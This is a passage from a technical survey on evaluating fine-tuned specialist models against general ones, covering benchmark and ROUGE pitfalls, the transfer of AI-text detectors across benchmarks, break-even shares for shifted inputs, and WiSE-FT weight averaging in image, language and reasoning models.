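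An easy benchmark can also make a small model look as good as a frontier one. *From Small to Large* (2026) compared six pairs of general models, each pair from one developer, on medical questions. The larger model's average lead was 13.4 points on one benchmark, 8.8 on the licensing-exam questions of MedQA and 1.3 on PubMedQA. If a small medical model came within two points of a frontier model on PubMedQA, that would be little evidence that fine-tuning helped, since small general models do the same on average.

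### What word overlap rewards

Laskar and colleagues scored written answers with ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Their scores for dialogue summaries suggest that ROUGE-1 mainly measures style. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights scored 36.2 and Qwen3.5 with 9 billion scored 37.0. The larger model has fifteen times as many weights and almost certainly writes better summaries, yet it scored less than a point higher. Fine-tuning then raised the smaller model's score by 12 points and the larger model's by 16, probably in large part by teaching them the length and phrasing of the reference summaries, which the prompt didn't describe.

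Laskar and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash rate the answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for Qwen3 8B on the written tasks:

| | Public: word overlap | Public: judge | Internal: word overlap | Internal: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, zero-shot | 38.8 | 3.92 | 45.8 | 3.51 |
| Specialists, full fine-tuning | 45.0 | 4.11 | 66.0 | 4.38 |
| Gain | 6.2 | 0.19 | 20.2 | 0.87 |

The judge's scale is four points wide, so the gains in its scores are about 5 per cent of the scale on the public tasks and 22 per cent on the internal ones. The gains in word overlap are similar, at 6 and 20 points out of 100. On average, then, word overlap doesn't seem to have exaggerated the benefit of fine-tuning, which was modest on the public data and large on Dialpad's own. But if the judge was given the reference answers, it may have rewarded the same house style that word overlap does.

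The public average also includes a 9.4-point loss for the specialists on question answering, alongside gains of 14.8 points on summaries and 12.9 on chatbot responses. Laskar and colleagues don't break the judge's ratings down by task, so it isn't clear whether those ratings also fell on question answering.

### The specialists that lost to their base models

The question-answering data come from *WixQA* (Cohen, Burg and colleagues, 2025), which draws on customer support at Wix, a company that makes website-building software. For the 200 "simulated" items, a language model condensed customers' chats with a support bot into single questions with short answers, and experts followed the instructions in the answers to check that they worked. The 200 "expert-written" items pair real customer questions with answers that support staff wrote from the help articles. Laskar and colleagues trained on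 the first set and tested on the second, so the company, the help articles and the task stayed the same. The models received the relevant articles in the prompt.

| Model | Base model, zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28.8 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 44.8 | 37.8 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.5 | 37.3 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.0 | 39.6 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 43.2 | 37.4 | 39.1 |
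| Qwen3.5 4B | 45.2 | 40.5 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.8 | 39.4 | 42.1 |

Six of the seven models got worse with either method. The multi-task Qwen3.5 9B that beat the closed models scored 38.7 here, 9 points below its base model.

Two explanations compete, since the training data were both scarce and different from the test data. The scores in the table favor the second. The base models range from 28.8 to 49.0, but after full fine-tuning all seven land between 37.2 and 40.5, as if they had hit the same ceiling. Answer length could produce such a ceiling. The median answer has 50 tokens in the simulated set and 172 in the expert-written set. Suppose a model learns to write 50-token answers, and every token also appears in the 172-token reference. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 50/172, or 0.29. ROUGE-1 usually combines the two as

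F1 = 2 · (1 × 0.29) / (1 + 0.29) ≈ 0.45

Even a perfect short answer would score only about 45. Cohen and colleagues also told the expert writers to copy from the help articles as much as possible, which favors a base model that quotes the articles at length.

A shortage of training examples alone would more naturally explain a failure to improve than a loss of 9 points. The same 200 examples raised the smallest model's score by 8 points, so they were enough to change a model's behavior. But 200 examples can also lead a large model to overfit, and LoRA's smaller losses are consistent with either explanation.

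WixQA contains the data to settle this. Training on 100 of the expert-written items and testing on the other 100 would keep the training data scarce but remove the shift between training and test data. The benchmark also has 6,221 synthetic items, which GPT-4o wrote from the help articles, with a median answer length of 130 tokens. Comparing a model trained on 200 of them with one trained on all 6,221 would show the effect of quantity. Comparing a model trained on 200 synthetic items with one trained on the 200 simulated items would show the effect of the source. Laskar and colleagues used only the simulated set.

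A lower word overlap doesn't always mean a worse answer. When Cohen and colleagues tested general models on the expert-written questions with their better search system, Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest ROUGE-1 (0.35) and the lowest rating for factual accuracy (0.76). GPT-4o had the lowest ROUGE-1 (0.30) and the highest accuracy rating (0.85). GPT-4o was also the judge, but Claude 3.7 also had a lower ROUGE-1 than Gemini and a higher accuracy rating. Short answers can still be a fault in customer support. One expert answer, for a customer locked out of an old email address, has 22 steps, which wouldn't fit into 50 tokens.

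### Detectors of AI-written text

A model's score on its home benchmark can be nearly perfect and still reveal little about its performance on other data. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed this in July 2026 for classifiers that decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, separately on four benchmarks and tested each detector on all four. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the human texts, then measured what percentage of the machine texts it caught:

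| Trained on | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | MAGE (ten kinds of text) | FAID (academic writing) | MIRAGE (five kinds of text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | **99.9** | 3.4 | 34.0 | 26.2 |
| MAGE | 52.9 | **80.1** | 3.8 | 24.2 |
| FAID | 83.2 | 3.5 | **92.4** | 37.5 |
| MIRAGE | 89.1 | 11.9 | 4.2 | **78.4** |

The detectors caught an average of 88 per cent on their home benchmarks and 31 per cent on the others. The drop was uneven, and the MIRAGE detector did better on peer reviews than on its home benchmark.

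These benchmarks differ in both the kinds of text and the models that generated it. To change only the kind of text, Shen and colleagues trained on nine of MAGE's ten domains and tested on the tenth, repeating this for each domain. The average catch rate was 58.8 per cent, compared with 80.1 per cent when all the domains were in the training data. But the 58.8 per cent figure depends on resetting the threshold for each new domain. Without that adjustment, the detectors gave 60 per cent of the human texts a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written.

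More varied training data helped only partly. Shen and colleagues pooled three benchmarks and tested on the fourth, this time reporting the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and detectors tested on the benchmark they were trained on all scored above 0.97. Compared with the best fine-tuned detector trained on a single outside benchmark, the best pooled detectors raised the score on MIRAGE from 0.828 to 0.868 but lowered it on FAID from 0.920 to 0.828. Pooling changed almost nothing on IntelLabs and MAGE, where the best pooled detectors scored 0.997 and 0.610. The MRI networks in Lin and Heckel's experiments benefited more consistently from varied training data.

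A little data from the new domain helped more. Shen and colleagues prepared a detector to adapt quickly, gave it ten labelled examples of each class from the new domain and combined its predictions with the original detector's. This raised the average catch rate on MAGE from 58.8 to 69.0 per cent, recovering about half of the drop from 80.1.

The study also shows how a weak baseline can inflate a specialist's lead. Earlier papers had often compared new detectors with one from 2019 that hadn't trained on the benchmark's data. On MIRAGE, that detector scored about 0.51, against 0.934 for the specialised detector published with the benchmark. Plain RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same 500 pairs of texts, reached 0.963, so the lead over the old detector came largely from having the benchmark's training data. The study didn't test a general-purpose language model, so it shows how far specialists' scores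 can fall but not whether a generalist would have done better.

### The break-even share

A specialist that wins on familiar inputs and loses on shifted ones can still be the better choice, depending on how common the shifted inputs are. Let *gain* be its lead over the generalist on familiar inputs, *loss* its deficit on shifted inputs, and p the share of inputs that are shifted. Its average lead is

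(1 − p) · gain − p · loss

Setting this to zero gives the share at which the two models tie:

p = gain / (gain + loss)

The specialist is better when the share of shifted images in the test set is below the break-even share, p. For CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, the gain on ImageNet is 9.6 points and the average loss on the five shifted sets is 4.8 points, so p = 9.6 / (9.6 + 4.8), or two thirds. This share depends on the kind of shift. If all the shifted images were sketches, the loss would be 3.0 points and p would be 0.76. If they were like those in ImageNet-A, the loss would be 12.3 points and p would be 0.44. On ImageNetV2 the fine-tuned model was also ahead, so there is no break-even point.

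A smaller share of off-task requests erases the specialist's advantage. For the chatbot specialist made from Qwen3 8B, with questions about help articles as the off-task requests, the break-even share is p = 12.9 / (12.9 + 30.9), or about 0.29. The base model is better if more than about 29 per cent of requests are off-task. This estimate is rough because the 12.9 points measure word overlap, not how often the specialist gives the right kind of reply.

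A benchmark that favours the specialist inflates its measured gain, and therefore the break-even share of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose Bridgewater's model did 10 points worse than a frontier model on unfamiliar documents, a figure invented for this example. With the 35-point gain over plainly prompted models, it would stay ahead until 78 per cent of the documents were unfamiliar. With the 6.5-point gain over the best model with the best prompt, it would stay ahead only until 39 per cent were.

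If an error on a shifted input is c times as harmful as one on a familiar input, the formula becomes p = gain / (gain + c · loss). For CLIP with c = 3, p falls from 0.67 to 0.40. A company also has to estimate p by sampling its own traffic, because no benchmark contains that number. The formula can't be applied to WixQA because Laskar and colleagues report no scores on new simulated questions, so the gain on familiar inputs is unknown.

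### When the narrow test is the right one

If nearly all of a model's inputs will resemble its training data, p is close to zero and the right test uses data from the same source. Dialpad needs calls sorted into its own 30 categories, so a model that doesn't know the company's conventions is worse for that job, however well it understands the calls. A fair comparison would still give the generalist those conventions, through definitions or worked examples.

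Worked examples don't always close the gap between a general-purpose model and a specialist. *OraclePhys* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 simulated building structures to find the storey that governs a building's behaviour under load. Claude Opus 4.8 found it in half of the harder cases. With 32 worked examples in its prompt, Claude did no better than a simple engineering formula and scored 0.30 below the small model on a scale from 0 to 1. This is much stronger evidence for the specialist than a zero-shot comparison, at least for structures like those in its training data.

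Specialists can also have practical advantages. In the anxiety study, MentalBERT came within 1.5 points of Claude Sonnet 5 on the original posts, and an organisation can run it without sending people's posts to an outside company. Bridgewater claims that its model costs 13.8 times less to run per task than the frontier alternative.

Bridgewater ran the evaluation itself, and it trained the model on a service sold by its partner, Thinking Machines Lab. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* notes. The model's advantage is still plausible, because the right answers are the judgments of Bridgewater's own investors, which no frontier model could have learned from public data. CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a Financial Times article, argues that this kind of advantage may last longer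 than the advantage of models built for whole fields such as medicine or law, which larger general models often soon overtake. Nobody has yet tested this prediction over several generations of models.

The 6.5-point lead may also change over time, because the topics that matter to investors change with the news. Bridgewater reports no separate score for documents written after its training data were collected. Repeating the test on each new month's documents would show whether the lead lasts.

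## Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights: the method and its results on images

A fine-tuned model can be more accurate than its base model on familiar inputs but less accurate on shifted ones. Instead of choosing between the two models, Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned CLIP in 2021, a method they named WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). The averaged model was more accurate than both, on ImageNet photos as well as on shifted images such as sketches and paintings.

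### How the averaging works

WiSE-FT starts with ordinary fine-tuning, which turns the base model's weights θ₀ into new weights θ₁. It then mixes the two sets, number by number:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

The mixing coefficient α is the fine-tuned model's share of the average. If a particular weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the fine-tuned one, it becomes 0.25 at α = 0.5. The averaged model is the same size as either of the two models, so it takes no more compute to run. Trying another α means recomputing the average and testing the result, with no further training. Both models must have the same architecture, because the method averages each weight with its counterpart. For a model fine-tuned with LoRA, the formula multiplies the trained addition by α, so that a layer computes W₀x + αBAx.

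If fine-tuning changed only the final layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. The frozen part of the network turns an image x into features g(x), and the final layer W turns these into a score for each class. So

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α)W₀ + αW₁] = (1 − α)g(x)ᵀW₀ + αg(x)ᵀW₁

Suppose both models receive a sketch of a lemon. The original model scores "lemon" 4 points above "tennis ball", and the fine-tuned model scores "tennis ball" 1 point above "lemon". At α = 0.5, "lemon" leads by 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the averaged model is right. Suppose also that, on a photo, the original model scores the wrong class 1 point above the right one, and the fine-tuned model scores the right class 3 points above the wrong one. The right class then leads by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Each model gets one of the two images wrong, but the averaged model gets both right for any α between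 0.25 and 0.8.

When fine-tuning has changed every layer, this equality no longer holds, and only experiments can show whether averaging works.

### Results on ImageNet and its shifted versions

These are the accuracies, in per cent, of the larger CLIP model after full fine-tuning on ImageNet and averaging at different values of α:

| α | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
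| 0 (original CLIP) | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| 0.25 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.75 | 87.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 (fully fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model beat the fine-tuned one by 8.3 points under shift and by 0.6 points on ImageNet. On each of the five shifted sets, it also beat the better of the original and fine-tuned models, by between 0.4 points (ImageNet-R) and 3.8 points (ImageNet Sketch). A developer with this model would not need to calculate a break-even share, because it is more accurate than the fine-tuned model on both kinds of input.

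The averaged model also kept some effective robustness. The trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for ImageNetV2 predicts a score of 77.7 per cent for a model that scores 86.8 per cent on ImageNet. The averaged model scored 79.5, so its effective robustness was 1.8 points, compared with 5.8 for the original CLIP and about zero for the fully fine-tuned model.

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy under shift more than training only the final layer did, but averaging the original model with the fully fine-tuned one gave higher accuracy. Averaging the original with a model that had only its final layer trained gave 83.7 per cent on ImageNet and 75.9 per cent under shift, about 3 points and 1 point lower than with the fully fine-tuned model.

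Wortsman and colleagues also looked for a simpler way to get the same result. They varied the learning rate and the number of epochs, stopped training early, and added a penalty for moving away from the original weights. None of these beat the models they got by varying α. Only a running average of the weights during training did about as well, and that is itself a form of weight averaging.

Averaging improved accuracy even on data like the fine-tuning data. Across seven datasets, the gain at α = 0.5 ranged from 0.6 percentage points on ImageNet to 2.8 on a collection of textures. On CIFAR-10, averaging halved the error rate from 1.4 to 0.7 per cent.

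### Other shifts and other pretrained models

Wortsman and colleagues repeated the experiment on six more shifted test sets. They trained only the final layer for the videos and used full fine-tuning for the rest. The wildlife figures are F1 scores on a 0–100 scale, and the others are percentages.

| Shifted test set | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 | Gain over fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
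| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2, a second re-collection of CIFAR-10 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 3.5 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, video frames | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | 9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust, video frames | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | 23.2 |

In the two largest gains, averaging recovered accuracy that had been lost in fine-tuning. The original CLIP was still more accurate than the averaged model on both video sets, so it was the better choice for those videos alone. The averaged model was the best of the three on the other four test sets. Averaging lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on data from the fine-tuning source.

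Other pretrained models did well on shifted data, but their results on ImageNet were less consistent. ALIGN and BASIC learned from captioned web images, as CLIP did. The fourth family, a vision transformer, learned from labeled images in the JFT dataset. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then average accuracy on its five shifted versions.

| Model | Original | Fully fine-tuned | Averaged, α = 0.5 |
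|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 |
| ViT-H, pretrained on JFT | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 |

Under distribution shift, every averaged model beat its fine-tuned version, by 2.3 to 9.2 points. But averaging lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.9 points for ALIGN and 2.5 for the JFT model. For BASIC-L, the equal average (α = 0.5) was slightly worse under shift than the original model. A different α would have avoided these losses. At α = 0.2, BASIC-L matched its fine-tuned version on ImageNet and reached 85.0 under shift. At α = 0.8, the JFT model came within 0.2 points of its fine-tuned version on ImageNet and still gained 2.2 under shift.

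The JFT model also shows that the method doesn't depend on captions. It had no caption-based classifier, so Wortsman and colleagues built a classifier by manually matching 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to JFT's labels.

### Why the average can beat both models

The original and fine-tuned models make different mistakes. When Wortsman and colleagues compared the original CLIP with a version whose final layer they had retrained, they found many images that only one of the two classified correctly. For averaging to help, the average also has to match the model that is right. It tends to do so because each model has a larger gap between its highest and second-highest class scores where it is more accurate. The gap was larger for the original model on shifted images and for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the original model's answer prevailed in the average more often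 on every shifted set except ImageNetV2.

If the benefit comes from complementary mistakes, it should also appear when the networks are unrelated, and it does. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of CLIP with those of an unrelated network, EfficientNet-B6. With three quarters of the weight on EfficientNet, accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.0% on ImageNet and from 62.3% to 72.9% under distribution shift. Averaging weights instead of outputs gives a similar benefit and requires running only one network on each image rather than two.

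The remaining puzzle is why averaging the weights of every layer should act like averaging outputs. It would do so exactly if the output changed in proportion to the weights on the straight line from θ₀ to θ₁, because then

f(θ₀ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)) = f(θ₀) + α[f(θ₁) − f(θ₀)] = (1 − α)f(θ₀) + αf(θ₁)

This is the approximation behind the neural tangent kernel, and it is more accurate when the weights change little. In the two-input network from the theory of feature distortion, the head starts at v = 1 and the features at (0.8, 1). Fine-tuning on the first input moves them to about v = 1.09 and (0.91, 1). Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights gives outputs of 0.90 for (1, 0) and 1.05 for (0, 1), and averaging the two models' outputs gives the same figures to two decimal places.

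Real networks follow the approximation only loosely, so Wortsman and colleagues also measured accuracy along the whole line. On ImageNet and all five shifted sets, it was never lower than if each image had been sent at random to one of the two models, with probability α of choosing the fine-tuned one. At α = 0.5, the averaged model scored 76.9 per cent under shift, where random choice would give 71.0. Earlier researchers had found a similar line of low error between two copies of a network fine-tuned separately from the same starting weights, a property called linear mode connectivity.

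Networks trained independently from random starting weights usually lack such a line, and their average does no better than guessing, because very different weights can compute the same function. For example, a network that computes v·b·x outputs x both when v = b = 1 and when v = b = −1. Averaging those weights gives v = b = 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0. Two large networks can also represent the same feature in different units. Fine-tuning avoids the problem because θ₁ starts at θ₀ and doesn't usually move far enough to rearrange the network.

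The average does not always beat both models. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), averaging a fine-tuned speech recogniser with its base gave an error rate of 8.71 per cent on Turkish speech from a new source. The two models had error rates of 7.95 and 9.18 per cent, so the better one alone would have made fewer errors. One explanation for why the average can beat both is that fine-tuned networks sit near the edge of a wide region of good solutions and averaging moves them towards its centre. Wortsman and colleagues cite this as a conjecture and leave the exact shape of the region as an open problem.

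### Choosing α without shifted data

Developers rarely have labelled examples of the shifts their model will face, so they have to choose α by a rule or with validation data. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing else is known. For their two main CLIP models, the best α in hindsight raised average accuracy across the five shifts by at most half a percentage point over 0.5.

Validation data are a poor guide to choosing α, as they are to choosing the learning rate, because validation accuracy can stay nearly flat while accuracy under shift falls. As α rose from 0.5 to 0.85, the larger CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy stayed between 86.8% and 87.1%, while its average accuracy under shift fell from 76.9% to 72.3%. ImageNet accuracy was highest at α = 0.6 to 0.7, where it was 0.3 points higher than at α = 0.5 but average accuracy under shift was 1 to 2 points lower.

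A safer rule might be to take the smallest α that matches the fine-tuned model's accuracy on validation data. Applied to the published accuracies, this rule gives α = 0.4 for the larger CLIP model (77.3 under shift) and 0.2 for BASIC-L (85.0), both higher than at the default. For ALIGN it gives 0.85, which avoids the loss on ImageNet but scores 76.7 under shift, against 78.4 at the default. This calculation was made in hindsight and uses ImageNet test scores in place of validation data.

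The choice of α also affects how newer methods compare with WiSE-FT. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports a WiSE-FT baseline on CLIP ViT-B/16 with 82.5 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, 75.1 on ImageNet-R and 47.6 on ImageNet-A. Those figures are almost the same as Wortsman and colleagues' at α = 0.7. At α = 0.5, the original experiments gave 81.7, 78.7 and 52.2. Part of a new method's lead over the α = 0.7 version under shift may therefore come from using a baseline α that suits ImageNet. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports such a procedure, choosing α from 0.1 to 0.9 by accuracy on in-distribution validation data.

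*ZooClaw-FashionSigLIP2* (2026) chose α for a fashion-search model using the test sets themselves. It tried ten values and kept the one with the largest worst-case lead over two rival models on its evaluation benchmarks. The paper argues that tuning a single number leaves little room for overfitting. That is fair, but the reported worst-case lead is the largest that any of the ten values produced, and the benchmarks no longer represent unseen shifts.

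### Weak base models and scarce data

Averaging can only bring back abilities that the base model had. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) found that averaging failed on Camelyon, a collection of tissue images in which models must spot tumours. On images from new hospitals, the original CLIP scored 51.6 per cent, where guessing scores 50. The fine-tuned model scored 94.3, and the half-and-half average scored 70.6. The problem was visible in validation data, because the average also scored 24 points below the fine-tuned model on familiar hospitals, so Singh and colleagues set α to 1.

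They report that WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method that significantly improved robustness on all three of their datasets, with large and small training sets. Choosing α = 1 on Camelyon changes the meaning of this result, because α = 1 is plain fine-tuning with no averaging.

Results on wildlife camera images, where CLIP is weak but better than guessing, are mixed. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging raised the score at new locations by 6.2 points. In *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025), averaging at α = 0.5 improved every fine-tuning method tested on DomainNet, where CLIP is strong, but made them worse on the wildlife images. The experiments may have differed in how they fine-tuned the model and how far it moved from the original. With a weak base model, a developer should at least test some values of α above 0.5.

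Scarce fine-tuning data are less of an obstacle than one might expect, but they change what averaging is good for. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 1, 5 and about 13 ImageNet images per class. The averaged model beat the untouched CLIP under shift each time, but by less than a point, so a developer could almost as well have skipped the fine-tuning. With a similar number of wildlife images, the benefit was larger. These are average per-class accuracies at new camera locations, where the untouched CLIP scored 16.8:

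| Training images | CLIP with LP-FT | CLIP with averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1,370 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| 12,973 | 23.9 | 31.6 |
| 25,931 | 29.8 | 35.4 |
| 129,809 (all) | 33.9 | 44.9 |

The comparison with LP-FT is imperfect because LP-FT starts from a newly trained final layer, while the averaged model started from CLIP's own caption-based classifier. That better start may explain part of the averaged model's lead.

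The best α also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. With one example per class, Wortsman and colleagues found that the original CLIP beat a version with a retrained final layer, and that mixes close to the original did best. With more examples, a larger α was better. This makes sense because fine-tuning on only a few images adds little useful information.

Networks without a ready-made classifier have no working base model to average with, so Singh and colleagues had to average a linear-probed network with its LP-FT version. They tried this on MSN, a network pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photos. After training on all the data, the averaged network's accuracy under shift was 12.7 points higher than the standard version's on Camelyon, but 0.9 points lower on ImageNet and 5.9 points lower on the wildlife images.

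### Later methods for image models

Model soups, a later method from Wortsman and others, average several models fine-tuned from the same base with different settings, and need not include the original model. In Singh and colleagues' tests on the full set of wildlife images, a soup of up to nine CLIP models scored 35.1 at new locations, compared with 44.9 for averaging a fine-tuned model with the original. *TRACER* (2026) groups other methods by whether they penalise changes to the model's weights or to its outputs during training.

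Averaging helps less when the fine-tuning method already keeps the model close to its base. Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, covered parts of the training photos with pieces of other photos and trained the model to match the original CLIP's output on them. Averaging the resulting model with CLIP hardly improved it. Similarly, the method in the 2025 work on difference vectors scored 63.2 per cent under shift, and averaging added only 0.3 points.

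The clearest test of this idea comes from video search. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) trains a search model to handle queries about time while keeping its general ability. It combines a loss for the new skill with a "keep" loss that penalises forgetting. Dropping the keep loss and averaging the weights after training gave about the same result. But averaging an ordinarily fine-tuned model did worse than the full method. With all weights trained, it was 0.8 points worse on general searches at α = 0.5, and 2.2 and 1.8 points worse on two of the tests about time. Averaging could therefore replace the keep loss, but not the better training for the new skill.

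The gains from better fine-tuning and from averaging can also combine. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), fine-tuning CLIP with a penalty that pushed it towards simpler functions gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning at every value of the mixing weight α, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift.

Averaging also shows whether fine-tuning has erased an ability or only suppressed it. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports such a test with an image–caption model fine-tuned on photos of 200 kinds of bird. On a separate collection of birds, the fine-tuned model put the right match first in 71.6 per cent of searches. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights equally (α = 0.5) raised this to 82.3 per cent, and also raised the score on the 200 kinds used for fine-tuning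 from 91.1 to 91.5. The experiment used one model and one training run.

Robustness to ordinary shifts doesn't extend to deliberate attacks. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, the original CLIP, the fine-tuned model and the averaged model all scored zero on versions of ImageNet with images altered to fool the model.

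## Weight averaging in language models and robots

Averaging the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version made CLIP more accurate on both familiar and shifted images. A classifier picks one label per image, but a language model writes its answer token by token and a robot makes hundreds of small movements in sequence, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, averaging still helped many language and robot models, but equal weighting (α = 0.5) was no longer a safe default, and with a weak base model the average could be much worse than the fine-tuned model.

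### Customer-support specialists

Laskar and colleagues averaged the weights of their customer-support specialists with those of their base models. The table gives the change in points from the original specialist at α = 0.5. "Other tasks" are the remaining three in the specialist's group.

| Model | Own task, public | Own task, internal | Other tasks, public | Other tasks, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
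| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.8 | −9.6 | +4.3 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −1.6 | −6.4 | +4.0 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | +1.0 | −1.1 | +14.8 | +9.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.2 | −2.6 | +6.9 | +10.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | +1.0 | +1.7 | +13.1 | +16.3 |

Weight averaging raised off-task scores for every model. Models with at least 4 billion weights lost at most 2.6 points on their own tasks, and Qwen3.5 9B improved both on its own tasks and off-task. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, lost 9.6 points on its own internal tasks, probably because its base model was weak on them. Before fine-tuning, it averaged 19.6 on those tasks, compared with 48.9 for Qwen3.5 9B.

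These gains look smaller next to the base models' scores. The next table shows the five models' average scores at different values of α. Laskar and colleagues report the middle three rows. The top and bottom rows can be calculated from their other scores, assuming every task counts equally.

| α | Own task, public | Own task, internal | Other tasks, public | Other tasks, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
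| 0 (base model) | 45.5 | 37.4 | 45.5 | 37.4 |
| 0.3 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 29.6 | 40.1 |
| 0.5 | 57.1 | 62.3 | 27.5 | 37.3 |
| 0.7 | 58.1 | 64.9 | 23.3 | 32.9 |
| 1 (specialist) | 57.2 | 65.8 | 18.9 | 28.2 |

On internal tasks they hadn't been trained for, the averaged models matched the base models at α = 0.5 and beat them by almost 3 points at α = 0.3. Training on one kind of call summary probably helped with another. On the public tasks, averaging at α = 0.5 recovered only about a third of what the specialists had lost. Even at α = 0.3, the averaged models scored 16 points below their base models on tasks they hadn't been trained for. A company that receives many requests outside the trained tasks would do better to send them to the base model.

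The best α also varied from one specialist to another. Laskar and colleagues tried values across the whole range for the call-outcome specialist made from Qwen3.5 9B. Its average with the base model scored 77.8 on call outcomes at α = 0.2 and 82.2 at α = 0.3, against the specialist's 84.4, so the average at 0.3 had nearly all of the gain with less than a third of the change in weights. At α = 0.2 it still scored 46.7 on action items and 53.8 on meeting summaries, where the specialist scored below 4. Call purpose was more fragile, with most of the ability lost between 0.2 and 0.4 and scores near zero beyond 0.3, so the default of 0.5 would have been a poor choice for this specialist.

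This sudden collapse makes sense if off-task failure is mainly a matter of output format. Suppose someone asks for a list of action items. The base model scores an ordinary opening word 6 points above a call-outcome label, and the specialist scores the label 14 points above the ordinary word. If averaging weights acts roughly like averaging outputs, the ordinary word leads by

6(1 − α) − 14α = 6 − 20α

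and the model starts answering with labels once α passes 0.3. Now suppose the request is to label a call. The base model puts a wrong label 2 points ahead, and the specialist puts the right one 8 points ahead. The right label leads by 8α − 2(1 − α) = 10α − 2, which is positive once α passes 0.2. With these invented numbers, only an α between 0.2 and 0.3 gets both requests right. CLIP doesn't have this problem, because its original and fine-tuned versions choose from the same list of classes.

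Laskar and colleagues found the useful range of α for one specialist from its scores on all four tasks, so a developer would need examples of off-task requests to do the same. They recommend choosing α based on how much off-task requests matter.

### Keeping a reasoning model's attempts varied

Many systems for solving mathematics problems sample several solutions from a model and then choose one, by majority vote or with a second model that scores them. Varied attempts help here, and fine-tuning tends to make the attempts more alike. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K attempts is right. If a model solves problem x with probability ρ on each independent attempt, then

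Pass@K(x) = 1 − (1 − ρ)^K

The table shows two invented models on two problems.

| Model | ρ, problem 1 | ρ, problem 2 | Average Pass@1 | Average Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Repetitive | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The repetitive model is better with one attempt but much worse with four, because it keeps giving the same wrong answer to problem 2.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, saw this pattern in real models. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs on 30,000 reworded mathematics problems, and sampled 100 solutions to each test question. Pass@1 kept improving throughout, but Pass@4 and Pass@32 peaked early and then fell. They also derive an upper limit for K of 2 or more:

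average Pass@K ≤ 1 − (m² + s²)^(K/2)

where m is the average probability of a wrong answer and s² is the variance of ρ across problems. For the two invented models and K = 4, the limits are 0.86 and 0.76. Fine-tuning lowered m, which helps, but raised s², because the models became nearly certain to solve some problems and nearly certain to fail others.

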